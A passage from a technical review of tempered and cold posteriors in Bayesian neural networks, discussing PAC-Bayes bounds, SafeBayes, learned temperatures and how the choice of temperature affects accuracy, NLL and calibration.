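For the ELBO, the construction works only while the hyperparameters stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues show that the q that maximises the reweighted ELBO also maximises a proper ELBO for the new model. The two objectives differ by the logarithm of the new prior's normalising constant, which does not depend on q but does depend on the original prior's variance. Learning that variance through the reweighted ELBO, as Harvey and colleagues do, is therefore not the same as maximising a bound on the new model's evidence. Computing the missing constant would require another integral over all D weights.

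### When the coldest posterior is the most accurate

Pitas and Arbel take a more sceptical view in *The fine print on tempered posteriors*. They used the Laplace approximation, whose Gaussian shrinks to the trained weights as κ grows, to test whether random weights improve accuracy at all over a single trained network. They tested ten trained networks on each of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

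Accuracy rose quickly with κ and then levelled off. The coldest posterior, in effect the single trained network, was almost always the most accurate. Some values of κ improved the ECE, but on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST they also lowered accuracy. The pattern was similar with data augmentation.

These results concern one Gaussian around one solution. Izmailov and colleagues used an accurate sampler that could move between distant solutions, and its predictions at T = 1 were clearly more accurate than those of a single SGD network, so random weights can help. Pitas and Arbel also used a covariance derived from a linearised network but ran the sampled weights through the full network. This mismatch may account for some of the accuracy lost at higher temperatures.

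### Bounds on the test loss

Pitas and Arbel explain the need for a temperature with PAC-Bayes bounds. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and such a bound limits the test loss using only the training loss, the prior and q. One version holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, for every q at once:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + [KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ] / (κN).

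Both averages are over weights drawn from q, and the losses are per example. Ψ measures how far the training loss can fall below the test loss by chance for networks drawn from the prior. It depends on κ but not on q, so for a given κ, the q that maximises the reweighted ELBO gives the lowest bound.

The proof measures the gap between the two losses on an exponential scale set by κ. A larger κ reduces the weight of the KL term but can raise Ψ, and this trade-off gives no particular reason to choose κ = 1. A Bayesian posterior describes which weights are probable given the data and the model, but Pitas and Arbel argue that good predictions on new data require a different guarantee.

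They computed another bound, due to Catoni, that applies directly to the error rate. As κ increased, the bound and the measured test error fell together. For this test they centred both the prior and q on weights learned from the training set, and evaluated the bound on separate data. They fixed the prior variance at 0.1, because choosing it by the estimated evidence made it almost zero.

However, Catoni's bound supports a choice of κ only within a limited range, so it cannot justify an arbitrarily cold posterior. If a classifier gets 10 per cent of the evaluation images wrong, the bound is at least 15 per cent at κ = 1 and at least 63 per cent at κ = 10, even with no KL term. Pitas and Arbel also warn that PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose.

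They also dispute the idea that temperature only corrects a wrong noise level or prior. They fitted Laplace approximations to ten networks with similar training and test errors, keeping the dataset, the prior and κ the same. At some temperatures, the test error still varied widely between networks. They point to the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, since the same amount of noise in the weights increases the loss more where the curvature is higher.

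The experiment shows that temperature can also compensate for a poor approximation to the posterior, but it does not show that the noise level and the prior were right. The result is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' construction, which is an algebraic identity. The identity holds whatever the reason for the improvement, so it cannot settle the disagreement about causes.

### Multipliers below 1

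Statisticians who work with wrong models often recommend the opposite adjustment. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate why with a regression problem whose true function is zero everywhere. They toss a coin for each data point. If it lands heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the label is pure noise. If it lands tails, the input and label are both zero. The model allows polynomials up to degree 50 and assumes the same noise level at every input.

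With 100 points, the ordinary posterior fits the noise and predicts poorly, even though the model includes the correct function. More data does not quickly help. In the experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew. With a single large model, it eventually recovered, but needed far more data than a correct model would.

The noiseless points cause the problem because averaging many wavy curves that all pass close to zero at the origin gives a prediction that is narrow there and wide elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single curve with constant noise, so the posterior gains log-likelihood by mixing curves that are each far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen see nothing wrong with the ordinary posterior for getting a good log score, but it fails if the goal is a low squared error.

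Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses κ by testing how well the posterior from the earlier data points predicts the next one. In this example it selects κ of about 0.4, and the fitted function stays close to zero. Choosing κ by the evidence, or by a criterion close to it, did not regularise enough. For a ridge regression with fixed noise, cross-validation with squared error worked much like SafeBayes, but cross-validation with the log score did not. They leave open how often real data behave like this.

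A likelihood multiplier below 1 helps when the posterior fits noise, for instance because the model assumes too little of it. A multiplier above 1 helps when the model assumes too much noise, when the prior is too strong, or when a restricted q blurs the predictions. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) finds that the best multiplier in one solvable model can be below 1, above 1 or infinite, depending on two parameters of the problem. An infinite multiplier reduces the posterior to a single best weight vector.

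*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) adds that the two research communities have different goals. People who train large networks on nearly noiseless labels mostly want good predictions from the average over weights. Statisticians who recommend a small κ usually have smaller, noisier datasets, and want the posterior to concentrate on the best single model or to give reliable intervals. When the model is wrong, an average over several weight settings can be closer to the truth than any one of them, so concentrating the posterior on one can worsen the NLL.

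Having little data is not by itself a reason to choose a small κ. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies agents that learn simple video games by trial and error, using a Bayesian network to predict future rewards. Lower temperatures were associated with better performance, even though the agents start with hardly any data.

### Learning the temperature before sampling

The usual way to choose a temperature is to run the sampler at several values and compare the results on validation data. Ng and colleagues propose a shortcut based on the sharpened likelihood above:

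1. Train the network by SGD, adjusting the weights and κ together to maximise the sharpened likelihood of the training labels.
2. Check the likelihood on validation data at intervals, and keep the κ from the best check.
3. Run the sampler once, at T = 1/κ.

In a test with cold posteriors, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, finding κ took 35 minutes and sampling took 327. A grid of ten temperatures would have taken 3,270 minutes, about nine times as long as both steps combined.

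The table gives squared errors in thousandths for three regression datasets, where lower is better, and accuracy in per cent for the image datasets.

| Method | Concrete | Energy | Naval | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 106 | 1.7 | 0.149 | 99.05 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Sampler, κ = 1 | 75 | 2.1 | 0.045 | 99.28 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Sampler, learned κ | 82 | 1.6 | 0.032 | 99.38 | 89.9 | 92.8 |
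| Sampler, grid search | 76 | 1.4 | 0.027 | 99.32 | 89.9 | 92.8 |

The learned κ did about as well as grid search on images and slightly worse in regression. It improved on κ = 1 everywhere except on the concrete data, where the difference was within the error bars. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 4.4 points with augmentation and 0.8 without it.

Ng and colleagues' theoretical argument is for linear regression, where κ sets the noise level and the labels provide information about it. In classification, the likelihood cannot determine κ. Doubling κ and halving the final layer's weights and biases leaves every sharpened probability unchanged, so the learned κ depends on where training starts and when it stops. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, five runs gave an average κ of 10.4 with a standard error of 9.5. The standard error of the accuracy was only 0.2 points, so the exact value of κ hardly mattered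 there.

They also compared the two ways of predicting from the same sampled weights. The sharpened probabilities generally gave a better NLL on the regression datasets and MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. One would expect a better NLL if the sharpened likelihood is the more realistic one.

### When the power hardly changes predictions

With enough data, the choice of κ may not matter. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that if the posterior concentrates around one best parameter setting as N grows, its predictions approach those of the maximum-likelihood estimate. This holds for every κ in a fixed range that excludes zero and infinity, whether or not the model is correct.

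Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from 100 observations, with a very wide prior. The predictive variance is 1 + 1/(100κ), which is 1.1 at κ = 0.1, 1.01 at κ = 1 and 1.0001 at κ = 100. Uncertainty about the mean is so small compared with the noise that multiplying or dividing it by ten barely changes the predictive variance. In a simulation of this kind, McLatchie and colleagues found that κ stopped mattering above a threshold that shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

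This makes it hard to choose κ by prediction quality. In small samples, cross-validation mostly selected either zero, which removes the influence of the data, or infinity, which removes the uncertainty. Checking the fitted model against the data may not help. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard Gaussian linear model, one proposed check cannot distinguish between values of κ at any sample size. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) shows that the posterior mean can lose its usual asymptotic normality once κ falls to about 1/√N, even if κ is chosen using the data.

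McLatchie and colleagues present the insensitivity to κ as a general form of the cold posterior effect, but changing the temperature moved ResNet-20's accuracy by several points with 50,000 images. They acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions, because the posterior does not concentrate around just one of the many equivalent weight settings. Ng and colleagues cite an approximation in which the average test loss of a regular, correct model exceeds its minimum by about D/(2N), whatever the value of κ. This approximation requires N to be large compared with D, so it does not apply to a network with 20 weights per label.

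### Accuracy, NLL and calibration

The best temperature depends on the measure. In Pitas and Arbel's experiments, accuracy was nearly always highest for the coldest posterior, while the best κ for NLL was below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset. Ng and colleagues report that in earlier work by Fortuin and colleagues, warmer posteriors tended to have a better ECE, with no general pattern for detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues, however, found slightly better calibration at lower temperatures on the film reviews. A temperature chosen for accuracy can therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs reliable probabilities.

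The measures can disagree even when the model is correct. Ng and colleagues work this out for the mean of a Gaussian with known variance σ². If the measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the true distribution, the best temperature is zero, because any uncertainty about the mean makes the prediction wider than the truth. For NLL with a very wide prior, it is

T = N(x̄ − μ)²/σ²,

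where x̄ is the sample mean and μ the true mean. This temperature averages 1 over repeated datasets, but it is below 1 in about 68 per cent of them. A small cold posterior effect on one dataset is thus weak evidence that a simple model is wrong. If a model estimates many such means at once and uses one temperature for all of them, the chance differences average out and the best temperature for NLL is close to 1.
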